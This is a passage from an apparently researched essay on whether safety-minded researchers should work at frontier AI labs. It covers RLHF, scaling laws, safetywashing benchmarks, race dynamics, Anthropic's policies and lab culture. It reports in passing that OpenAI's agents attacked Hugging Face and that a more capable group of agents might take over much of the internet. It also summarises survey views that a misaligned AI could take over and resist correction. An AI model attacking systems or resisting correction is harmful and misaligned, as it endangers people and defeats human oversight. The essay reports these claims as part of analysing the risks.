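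According to Anthropic, the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Two of its members, Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper, and Brown became the first author of the GPT-3 paper. People who had started with a safety method were now building the most capable language model in the world and publishing how to build better ones. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people in the industry nevertheless regard Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI progress.

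RLHF at least made models behave better, but a scaling law only predicts how much better a bigger model will be at its task. Its main use for safety is as a vague warning of what is coming. In 2022, many of the same people, by then at Anthropic, pointed out that a model's overall performance is predictable but its specific abilities are not, and discussed what this means for policy (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Scaling laws are therefore more useful to an investor, who needs to know only that the next model will be better, than to someone worried about catastrophe, who needs to know whether it will be able to break into computers.

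The usual defence is again that others would have built such a model anyway. Researchers at Google with no particular interest in AGI safety had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment either. By Anthropic's account, the computing power used for the largest models was already growing tenfold every year in the mid-2010s. Someone would therefore probably have tried a model of GPT-3's size within a few years. But a few years is much longer than the weeks at issue in the argument over RLHF. If the safety-minded team brought GPT-3 forward by even one year, that probably sped up capabilities more than RLHF did.

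### How much one researcher speeds up AI

Most people deciding on a job offer will never write anything as influential as the RLHF or scaling-law papers. Among the 80,000 Hours respondents, Expert 8 counted each researcher as one of about 6,000 at NeurIPS, and Expert 9 objected that a few people account for much of the progress.

A simple calculation illustrates how far apart these two views are. If progress were proportional to the number of people working on it, one average researcher who joined a field of 6,000 for five years would move it ahead by 5/6,000 of a year, or about seven hours. Someone who contributed as much as 100 average researchers would move it ahead by about a month.

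This assumption is crude and may exaggerate the average researcher's effect, because progress also depends on computing power and 6,000 people probably don't make twice as much progress as 3,000. Accounting for replaceability, which the calculation ignores, would reduce the figure further. On the other hand, many NeurIPS authors work on subjects that have little to do with AGI. If only 1,000 people contributed to progress toward AGI, the average researcher among them would advance the field by nearly two days.

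Christiano's estimate of his own effect falls between the two cases. He put it at a few tenths of a percent of progress, which is what about 20 average researchers would contribute in a field of 6,000. Expert 11 imagined a single stroke of genius that brings AGI six months closer, about 600 times what the average researcher does in five years. The expert thought that anyone who had such an idea should probably not tell their employer.

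Whether a few hours or a month is too much depends on what the same person does for safety, and on how bad it is for AI to arrive sooner. Expert 1 suggested a way to compare them. Let *k* be the harm of getting AGI a month sooner, divided by the good of having safety research a month further along. Someone who brings AGI forward by a time *a* and advances safety research by a time *s* does more good than harm if

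*s* > *k* × *a*.

By the same crude reasoning, the average person among the roughly 300 working on AI risk in 2022 advances safety research by 5/300 of a year, or six days, over five years. The table uses the worst case for spillover, in which all of that person's safety work advances capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities job would.

| Researcher, over five years | AGI arrives sooner by | Safety research advances by | Harmful overall if *k* is above |
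|---|---|---|---|
| Average at both | 7 hours | 6 days | 20 |
| Worth 100 people at both | 1 month | 20 months | 20 |
| Worth 100 at capabilities, average at safety | 1 month | 6 days | 0.2 |

The threshold is high for the first two people because the safety field was so small that one more person made a big difference. If losing a month before AGI costs the field a month of work, *k* is about 1, and the first two do much more good than harm, while the third does more harm than good. An outstanding engineer who joins a safety team but mostly ends up improving models is in roughly the third person's position. Someone in a pure capabilities job does nothing directly for safety, so at any positive value of *k* the job needs some other justification, such as training or influence.

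People in the debate disagreed about *k* more than any other part of this calculation. Christiano and Expert 8 thought it was low, because the most useful safety work would happen later, with systems much closer to being dangerous, so losing some time now would do little harm. Expert 9 thought alignment was already so far behind that any slowdown helped. If, as Expert 3 assumed, extra researchers can't speed up alignment work, then *s* is zero and even seven hours is a loss.

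The same test applies to RLHF. If RLHF sped up capabilities by four to eight weeks, as the critic estimated, and *k* is 1, it was worth it if it advanced alignment by at least as much. With 300 people in the field in 2022, that equals about 23 to 46 years of one person's work. If RLHF was a real step towards aligning more capable systems, as Christiano believed, it could easily have been worth that much. Joe Rogero of MIRI thought the hard problems remained as unsolved as before, in which case RLHF would not have justified speeding up capabilities by even a day.

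### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

These sums count safety and capabilities separately. Expert 2, who defended amplification, doubted that safety researchers could limit themselves to work that advanced only safety, because a complete solution to alignment would also need methods that make systems more capable.

Expert 8 went further and thought the line between safety and capabilities work was often too blurred to guide decisions. Even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a deeper problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Expert 9 accepted that much of the best alignment work also advances capabilities, but pointed out that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. If that is right, the blurred line is a reason to tolerate some capabilities gains from safety research, but not to call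 ordinary capabilities research safety work.

Some researchers have tried to measure the overlap. In a mostly philosophical 2022 paper, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued that safety research should make AI safer than general progress alone would. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), they and others tested how far the field's own benchmarks met that standard. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score, based on 12 tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on various safety benchmarks.

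A correlation of 100% would mean the safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score. Two ordinary capabilities benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
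| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore improve its results on the first four just by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. This would not work on the last two, because more capable models tended to do worse on them. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which group a benchmark would fall into, and they wanted every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general capabilities.

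They were especially critical of research on supervising systems more capable than people, which includes the amplification that Expert 2 defended. Both datasets they examined from this research behaved like ordinary capabilities tests, and they thought many of the methods developed on them were general capabilities work labeled as something else. This doesn't refute Expert 2, who had claimed only that alignment needs amplification, not that amplification is separate from capabilities. But it means that better results on those datasets are poor evidence of greater safety.

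The correlations don't show how much safety research has sped up AI, though. They compare different models, so they indicate whether more capable models tend to do better on a benchmark, not how making a model safer affects its capabilities. Measuring that effect requires applying a safety method to one model and testing its capabilities before and after.

Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this with InstructGPT. At first, RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training back in recovered most of the loss, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on some of the tests. RLHF slightly reduced capabilities as measured by tests like these, but it did more to give customers what they wanted than making the model a hundred times larger. Expert 6 thought the test results mattered more for catastrophic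 risk, because aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world. Critics of RLHF worried more about the gain in usefulness, since useful models attract the money that pays for more capable ones.

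## Whether safety-minded staff fed the race or made it safer

Critics of lab jobs worried that safety researchers give their employer a reputation for being careful, whatever their research achieves. This reputation helps attract money, because investors don't want to pay for a disaster. A safety team also makes it easier to hire idealists who would refuse to work for a company that ignored the danger, and it reassures regulators who might otherwise step in. It makes building AGI look like something responsible people do. If this legitimacy argument is right, a safety researcher can help a lab win the race without improving its models.

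The best evidence about recruits comes from the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters. Amodei describes the recruits' feedback to explain how Anthropic improves its competitors, but these recruits also build Anthropic's models, so its reputation makes it a stronger competitor too.

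Investors probably cared about safety most in the early years. In August 2022, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he thought most of the $580 million Anthropic had just raised came from effective altruists and people around LessWrong who believed its safety-conscious pitch. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). By then it had products to sell, and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down and reduce its revenue.

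One junior researcher adds almost nothing to a lab's reputation, so the argument that safety staff lend labs legitimacy applies mainly to well-known researchers and to safety teams as a whole.

### Safety-washing or a sincere team with little power

Safety-washing means using safety staff or safety language to look more careful than one is. The researchers may not know it is happening. Executives can show a sincere and talented team to visitors and ignore its advice. From outside, such a company looks much like one whose leaders mean well but keep giving in to deadlines, since both publish good safety papers and ship their products on time. OpenAI's superalignment team did not get the chips it expected, but that alone doesn't show whether the company's leaders ever meant to provide them.

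Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

- Do the leaders say the same things in private as in public? A company that calls for strict rules and lobbies for weak ones is managing its image.
- What do they say after overruling the safety team? Leaders who simply had other priorities can admit it, while leaders who are safety-washing will keep advertising the commitment they dropped.
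- Do they let outsiders check their claims? A careful company benefits from proving that it is careful, though it also has trade secrets to protect.
- Do they accept a real cost for safety when no scandal or regulator is forcing them to?

An applicant can find out some of this before accepting an offer by asking the safety team when they last requested a delay and what happened.

### Alexander's reply to the critics

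Alexander wrote that readers of his posts on AI safety most often asked why the movement wasn't more hostile to AI companies. He answered in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, where he asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which people from oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI was in roughly this situation, with two of the biggest safety teams working at the two biggest capabilities companies.

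He understood why people who believe that AI could end the world, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, might disapprove of a friend who takes a capabilities job. But he thought a campaign to shame the labs would mostly hurt the companies that would respond to it, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. Using hypothetical dates, he asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. Regulation could slow all the American companies at once, but it wouldn't bind China, which gets superintelligence in 2048 in the same example.

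Alexander also thought the existing alliance was worth keeping. The labs paid their safety teams well and gave them the latest models, and he believed the teams did good work and weren't "just window-dressing". Like the people who argued against shunning capabilities researchers, he feared a backlash in which AI researchers would come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

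His argument is about what to do once relatively careful companies are already ahead, and it doesn't depend on whether founding the labs was a good idea. He thought OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, as Hoffman had argued, and he expected Anthropic to go the same way eventually.

### What the reply depends on

Alexander's conclusion depends on careful labs using their lead for safety. He expected OpenAI to try whatever alignment methods existed by 2040, even if they added time and expense, and he quoted Demis Hassabis saying that it might be best to pause as superintelligence got close. Bostrom (2017) had explained in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* why such caution requires a lead. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system after the rest of it works. If a less careful rival is only three months behind, the team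 may lose its lead, and its influence over what happens next, by doing this work. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. Even with a lead, though, a lab's leaders still have to choose to be careful.

The reply also depends on hostility hurting the careful labs and leaving their rivals unaffected. Alexander was probably right that shame would work this way. But Facebook's researchers learned from what OpenAI and DeepMind published, so if those labs had slowed down, Facebook might have too. And an engineer who turned down OpenAI out of fear of AI wouldn't have gone to Facebook instead. Refusing to work at the leading labs could therefore have delayed everyone, although nobody knows by how much.

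Finally, the extra time has to be short. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careful lab builds superintelligence, and 50% if a careless lab builds it in the same year. Each further year of alignment research then cuts the careless lab's risk by a fraction *g*. Waiting *n* years for the careless lab is safer if

0.5 × (1 − *g*)^*n* < 0.3.

With Alexander's gap of four years, waiting is the better choice only if *g* is more than about 12%. He acknowledged that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060. With that 30-year gap, a *g* of 1.7% is enough. If the supposedly careful lab is no safer than the other, any progress at all is enough. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the labs' conduct and the size of their lead.

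There is now a little evidence about the size of the lead. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. In October, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That gap of about eight months is far shorter than the eight years in Alexander's example, though it covers only one skill and doesn't show who will build superintelligence first. As Alexander argued, slowing only the leaders is less useful when the gap is small. A small gap also leaves the leaders less time to spend on safety.

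### Good faith between labs

Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought the danger from AI depended mainly on how the first two to five labs to build transformative AI would treat each other and the public. If those labs could deal with each other in good faith, they might agree on norms and enforce them, and so prevent many smaller labs from forming and doing something rash. Expert 11 therefore thought even a capabilities job at a major lab was probably good for the world if the employee helped build trust between the labs.

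The expert suggested measuring an employee's contribution by how much it reduces fear between labs. Suppose Lab A fears that Lab B will turn on it if B gets transformative AI first. An employee who lowers A's estimate of that chance by 1%, without deceiving anyone, has made a significant contribution. A reduction of 0.1% might be too little to justify capabilities work, and 10% would be more than enough. People who can't judge whether they are having such an effect should probably not work on capabilities anywhere.

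This is a demanding test for most recruits. Someone who negotiates safety standards between two labs might pass it, but an engineer who makes training runs cheaper has no obvious way to change what a rival's leaders believe. A researcher can also reduce trust. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute, and if the split made each lab's leaders more suspicious of the other's, that suspicion could outweigh the good faith that many ordinary employees build up. In 2021 Anthropic was also a new, smaller lab, founded to reduce risk. Expert 11 wanted to stop many such labs from forming, and listed rash attempts to reduce risk among the dangers.

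Expert 9 rejected the case for helping "friendly" labs win, and told readers to defy such arguments. They called people who speed up AI so that the most safety-minded companies build it first "extremely irresponsible". The two experts could still agree about someone who works on relations between labs without speeding any of them up.

### Why Anthropic's founders wanted another lab

Amodei has since explained that he thought one more lab could make AI safer because the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. In his view, a careful company could publish safety methods for others to adopt, attract good staff through responsible practices that competitors would then copy, and inform the public about the risks. He calls this a "race to the top". The plan was for Anthropic to make the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.

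Some supporters understood that Anthropic would also avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. A magazine profile saved on Readwise describes the company hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet and notes that slowing down was "effectively what Amodei had promised to do" when he helped found it. The understanding seems to have been informal rather than a published commitment, so it is hard to say exactly what the company had committed to.

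Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush to release chatbots began anyway. Anthropic's supporters can point out that it passed up the chance to start the rush, but its restraint delayed the rush by only a few months.

Amodei now acknowledges a "real tension", because being ahead gives Anthropic more power to pull its competitors towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages its rivals to do both.

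### The pause pledge and the Mythos delay

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This follows Bostrom's reasoning, since a lab that pauses in a close race may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every lab adopts the same rule, none will pause in a close race, because none has a significant lead. People who worried about races valued the old pledge because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the lab.

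Anthropic did have a lead that February, and gave up part of it. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Before then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is better evidence than a promise, because it probably cost the company a lot of sales. However, Anthropic delayed a release while its researchers could keep working on the next model, so the delay did not necessarily give alignment researchers more time before AGI.

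### The call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei still expected others to go ahead whatever Anthropic did. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's essay that month as a commitment to racing. By September Amodei had changed his mind about the pace. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had done so because AI had started to speed up the development of more AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

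He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. He wrote that the agreement between companies would need government help, partly because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

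Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were different, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. This is the most favourable account of a safety-minded lab's strategy: it keeps up until the models are worth studying, then slows down. The strategy works only if other labs slow down too, or if the lab is far enough ahead to slow down alone.

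Rivals voiced support. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, and Musk proposed no policy. A month earlier, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to follow such rules. Even OpenAI's pauses that year were its own decisions.

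The governments were less welcoming. President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The White House got the big American companies to sign a voluntary accord later in September that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. It also set up a channel with China for reporting incidents. Both are real changes, but neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

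### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had discussed with congressional staff. The draft gave outsiders a rare chance to compare the company's public statements with its private requests. In June, Anthropic had publicly urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

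The draft would have overridden some state laws in exchange for federal rules that many safety advocates considered weak. The government could have sought to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and immediate danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The Commerce Department would have had to go to court to block it, and developers could have paid their own auditors.

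Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that officials had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a law, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Charlie Bullock, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than a bill already before Congress. He suggested that there could be an innocent reason for limiting the power to shut models down, since a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained instead that the draft would cover too much of Silicon Valley.

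Cimino soon said that Anthropic would revise the sections on state laws, risk thresholds and auditors. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The change came after a leak and public criticism. The draft is evidence that the company's lobbying differed from its image, though less than if it had secretly opposed regulation. If Anthropic's safety-minded employees objected to the draft earlier, they did not stop it from reaching Congress.

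### A safer competitor or one more racer

The leak led to a public exchange that sets out both views of Anthropic. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine reasons for doubt, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the abandoned pause pledge, the draft bill, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money, including the Mythos delay, strict filters against biological weapons, support for a California safety law, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these were costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

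Both lists can be accurate, because a company can be unusually careful about its customers and still race. Amodei's list is mostly about how Anthropic releases and sells its models, and Calvin's is largely about how fast it develops them.

The evidence on speed favours Calvin. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR in and shown it unreleased results, which a company that was only safety-washing would be less likely to do. It also removed a lot from the published report, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Mowshowitz then disputed Anthropic's judgement that its newest model had not crossed one of the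 company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy, arguing in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate made such confidence unjustified.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next flagship model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become.

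This was a delay in development, unlike the Mythos decision. Tech Trenches' sceptical post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't properly check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the post also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would be a legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

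Six weeks is small compared with the acceleration. A company working at twice last year's speed could stop completely for six weeks and still do in a year what would have taken 92 weeks at last year's pace. Anthropic did not stop completely, since it continued smaller experiments.

Amodei's standard was that the world should be safer with Anthropic than without it. If the company was several months ahead in February 2026, the frontier would probably have been some months further back without it, unless its staff had done the same work elsewhere. But Anthropic has also got competitors to copy some of its practices, most clearly when OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. By December those evaluators had only recently started work, and according to Mowshowitz, the labs were already giving them less access than employees have.

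## Whether working at a lab changes what researchers believe and say

Outside evaluators still see less of a lab than its employees do, so the public depends on employees to tell it how dangerous the work is. Critics of lab jobs doubted that employees would stay reliable, and worried about co-option, in which a researcher's beliefs or public statements shift towards the employer's interest.

Researchers' beliefs and public statements can change separately. One employee may sincerely come to think that alignment is easier than it looked from outside, while another stays worried but stops saying so in public. The evidence about speech is much better, because companies often put restrictions on it in writing.

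### How a job might change someone's mind

Motivated reasoning means judging an argument partly by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. An engineer who hears an argument that their work may help kill everyone has a strong reason to look for flaws in it. They will find some possible flaws, because the argument rests on predictions about systems nobody has built. They may look much less hard for flaws in an argument that their work is harmless.

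Colleagues also influence what researchers believe and say. People treat the opinions of those around them as evidence, and few enjoy being the only one who thinks the project should stop. Lab colleagues often know a lot about AI, so a newcomer should learn from them, but it is hard for the newcomer to tell whether their views are changing because they are learning or because they want to fit in.

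Lab employees also receive much of their pay in shares, which are worth more if the company does well. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares were "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. If he is right, few employees consciously weigh their shares against their fears about AI, but a financial stake can still make a conclusion more comfortable without their noticing.

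In the survey by 80,000 Hours, Expert 1 said that, in their experience, people at capabilities labs "tend to systematically have or develop views" that alignment will be fairly easy. Expert 1 guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explained a significant part of this. Expert 4 feared that a recruit would come to think the risk was overblown without having heard a good argument for that view. Expert 4 called this value drift and thought people underestimated it.

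Expert 4's precautions are keeping worried friends and reading about the risk, and Expert 1 prefers splitting a career between labs and other places. These expose a recruit to different pressures but don't remove pressure altogether. A recruit may want to fit in with worried friends too, and someone at MIRI whose salary and reputation depend on alignment being very hard has a motive to believe that it is. A recruit who changes their mind at a lab may also be right, since employees see evidence that outsiders don't. To help tell, Expert 4's description suggests asking whether the argument that persuaded the recruit would have persuaded them before they started. A recruit could write down their beliefs on the first day, along with what would change them, and give the page to a friend outside the lab.

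### The rival explanation: who joins and who leaves

Expert 1's phrase "have or develop" covers both the possibility that working at a lab changes researchers' minds and the possibility that people who already think alignment is manageable are more likely to take a lab job. In the second case, the lab would be full of optimists even if it never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose 100 researchers take the risk seriously, and half of them think alignment is manageable. If 60% of these optimists and 20% of the pessimists join a lab, the lab employs 30 optimists and 10 pessimists. Three-quarters of its researchers are then optimists, compared with a third of those outside. A lab that hired 20 of each and converted half its pessimists would also have 30 optimists and 10 pessimists. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why counting the optimists at a lab isn't enough to tell whether working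 there made them optimistic.

Departures add to the effect. If half of the ten pessimists resign, the optimists' share rises to 86%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. If worry drove them out, the people who remained would have been less worried on average.

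People can also come to take AGI or its risks more seriously after joining a lab. Jacob Hilton noticed that some OpenAI employees came to care about existential risk after joining. A DeepMind employee described colleagues who had come for interesting machine-learning work without thinking much about AGI, but who later began to find the prospect of building it much more real.

Even when a researcher's opinion is well documented, it is hard to tell whether working at a lab shaped it. A research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team said in a talk at their old university that getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals isn't hard as a matter of computer science. One reader was shocked, and pointed out that MIRI had failed to solve this problem in two decades. The scientist replied that MIRI had failed partly because its ideas were wrong. Expert 1 had noticed this kind of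 optimism at labs. But in the same talk the scientist said they wished the AI boom had never happened, a view that their employer's interests don't easily explain.

A good way to test whether working at a lab changes researchers' views would be to ask them the same questions before they apply and again a few years later. The best comparison would be with people the lab narrowly rejected, because they also wanted the job and had similar qualifications. If the people who were hired became more optimistic than those who were rejected, the job would be the likely cause. The follow-up would have to include people who had since left the lab, or the pessimists who resigned would be missing from the results.

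Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI researchers, and from 2015 to 2022 the field was too small for one. If 30% of the people who joined a lab became more optimistic, compared with 15% of those who didn't, a study would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind together had only 50 to 55 people working on alignment. The labs have since grown enough to make a study feasible. A career adviser could start one without a lab's permission, since advisers meet many applicants before the labs do.

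### What eight DeepMind researchers believed in 2022

DeepMind's alignment team left a rare record of what lab employees thought. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone. That August, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reported, without names, how much eight members of the team agreed with each argument.

The respondents agreed most with several of the arguments about the danger, and had not come to think it overblown. These included the claims that a capable enough misaligned AI could easily take over, that training a system on an exact objective doesn't guarantee it will pursue that objective, and that nobody has a reliable measure of whether an AI's output is aligned. They also largely agreed that a system good at pursuing goals doesn't naturally accept correction, although some thought they could avoid building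 a system that pursues goals so single-mindedly. One respondent strongly agreed that AI wouldn't stop at the human level, and thought this might be a major disagreement with the wider machine-learning field.

The team disagreed most with arguments that left little for them to do. Yudkowsky thought that survival required a "pivotal act", a powerful step that would prevent everyone else from building a misaligned AGI. The team accepted that somebody had to end the dangerous period, but rejected the idea that a few people would do it in one sudden move. They also disagreed that a world likely to survive would already have the kind of plan he had in mind. They were divided on whether the world could refrain from building AGI. One respondent thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western labs seemed feasible and might be enough to buy time.

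Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since a safety researcher can comfortably believe that the problem is hard but not that the work is futile. However, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before, had made some of the same objections, and several respondents cited him. The objections may also be right.

The tally can't show how much working at the lab shaped the respondents' views. The eight were only part of the team, and they didn't record what they had believed before joining. They also gave each argument a single rating, though they often agreed with the statement but not with how much it added to the risk. The person who ran the survey later thought separate ratings would have been better.

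The organiser had hoped other groups would run the same survey, and a few people asked for the template, but none seemed to have followed through. Answers from MIRI and Redwood would at least have shown how far opinions inside and outside the labs differed. In a later review, the organiser guessed that the team's views had stayed much the same or moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. The organiser had become more hopeful about global cooperation because of progress on AI governance, and was surprised by how little language models tended to pursue goals by any available means. Outsiders can check both reasons, unlike whatever persuaded Expert 4's hypothetical recruit.

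### Publication review and the Gebru case

Employees who stay worried about AI risk may still be unable to publish what they think. Labs review papers before release, and they have good reasons to, such as protecting trade secrets and withholding dangerous methods. Yudkowsky and other critics wanted labs to publish much less. But managers who can hold back papers that would speed up AI can also hold back papers that would embarrass the company, and readers don't see the papers in either case.

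The best-known dispute of the period began over Google's internal review of a paper. Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI, and in 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, including bias and the energy that training requires. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, and it said publicly that the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

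In both accounts, Gebru lost her job in a dispute over a paper critical of a technology Google was developing. She worked on present harms rather than extinction, so her case doesn't show how Google would have treated a paper about AGI. But it did show other employees what could happen if they refused to back down.

Google had also given its scientists more general instructions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which the company told them to "strike a positive tone". They had to consult Google's policy and public-relations teams about research on certain topics, such as the effects of AI. A researcher who knows that a public-relations team will read the draft may soften it before anyone asks.

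### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's restrictions extended to people who had left. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quoted.

The pressure to sign came from vested shares, which employees had already earned and would normally keep when they left. OpenAI's documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose these shares, which for many were worth millions of dollars. In at least two cases, OpenAI allowed only seven days and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign the first version, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from the occasional sales where staff of the then private company could turn their shares into cash, which would have left him with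 shares that were of little use to him.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. TIME valued the shares he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be able to criticise it later. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he couldn't discuss everything he had seen.

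Some people who admired his decision wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One argued that nobody who had signed such an agreement with a major lab should hold a leadership position in AI safety, so refusing was worth giving up the money. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood thought this conflated two kinds of agreement. He had signed OpenAI's confidentiality agreements at least three times, once just to attend an event, and considered them ordinary. A confidentiality agreement covers what someone learned from the company, while a non-disparagement agreement can stop them from criticising it even on the basis of public information. Shlegeris thought that a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify people from roles in which others might read their silence as approval.

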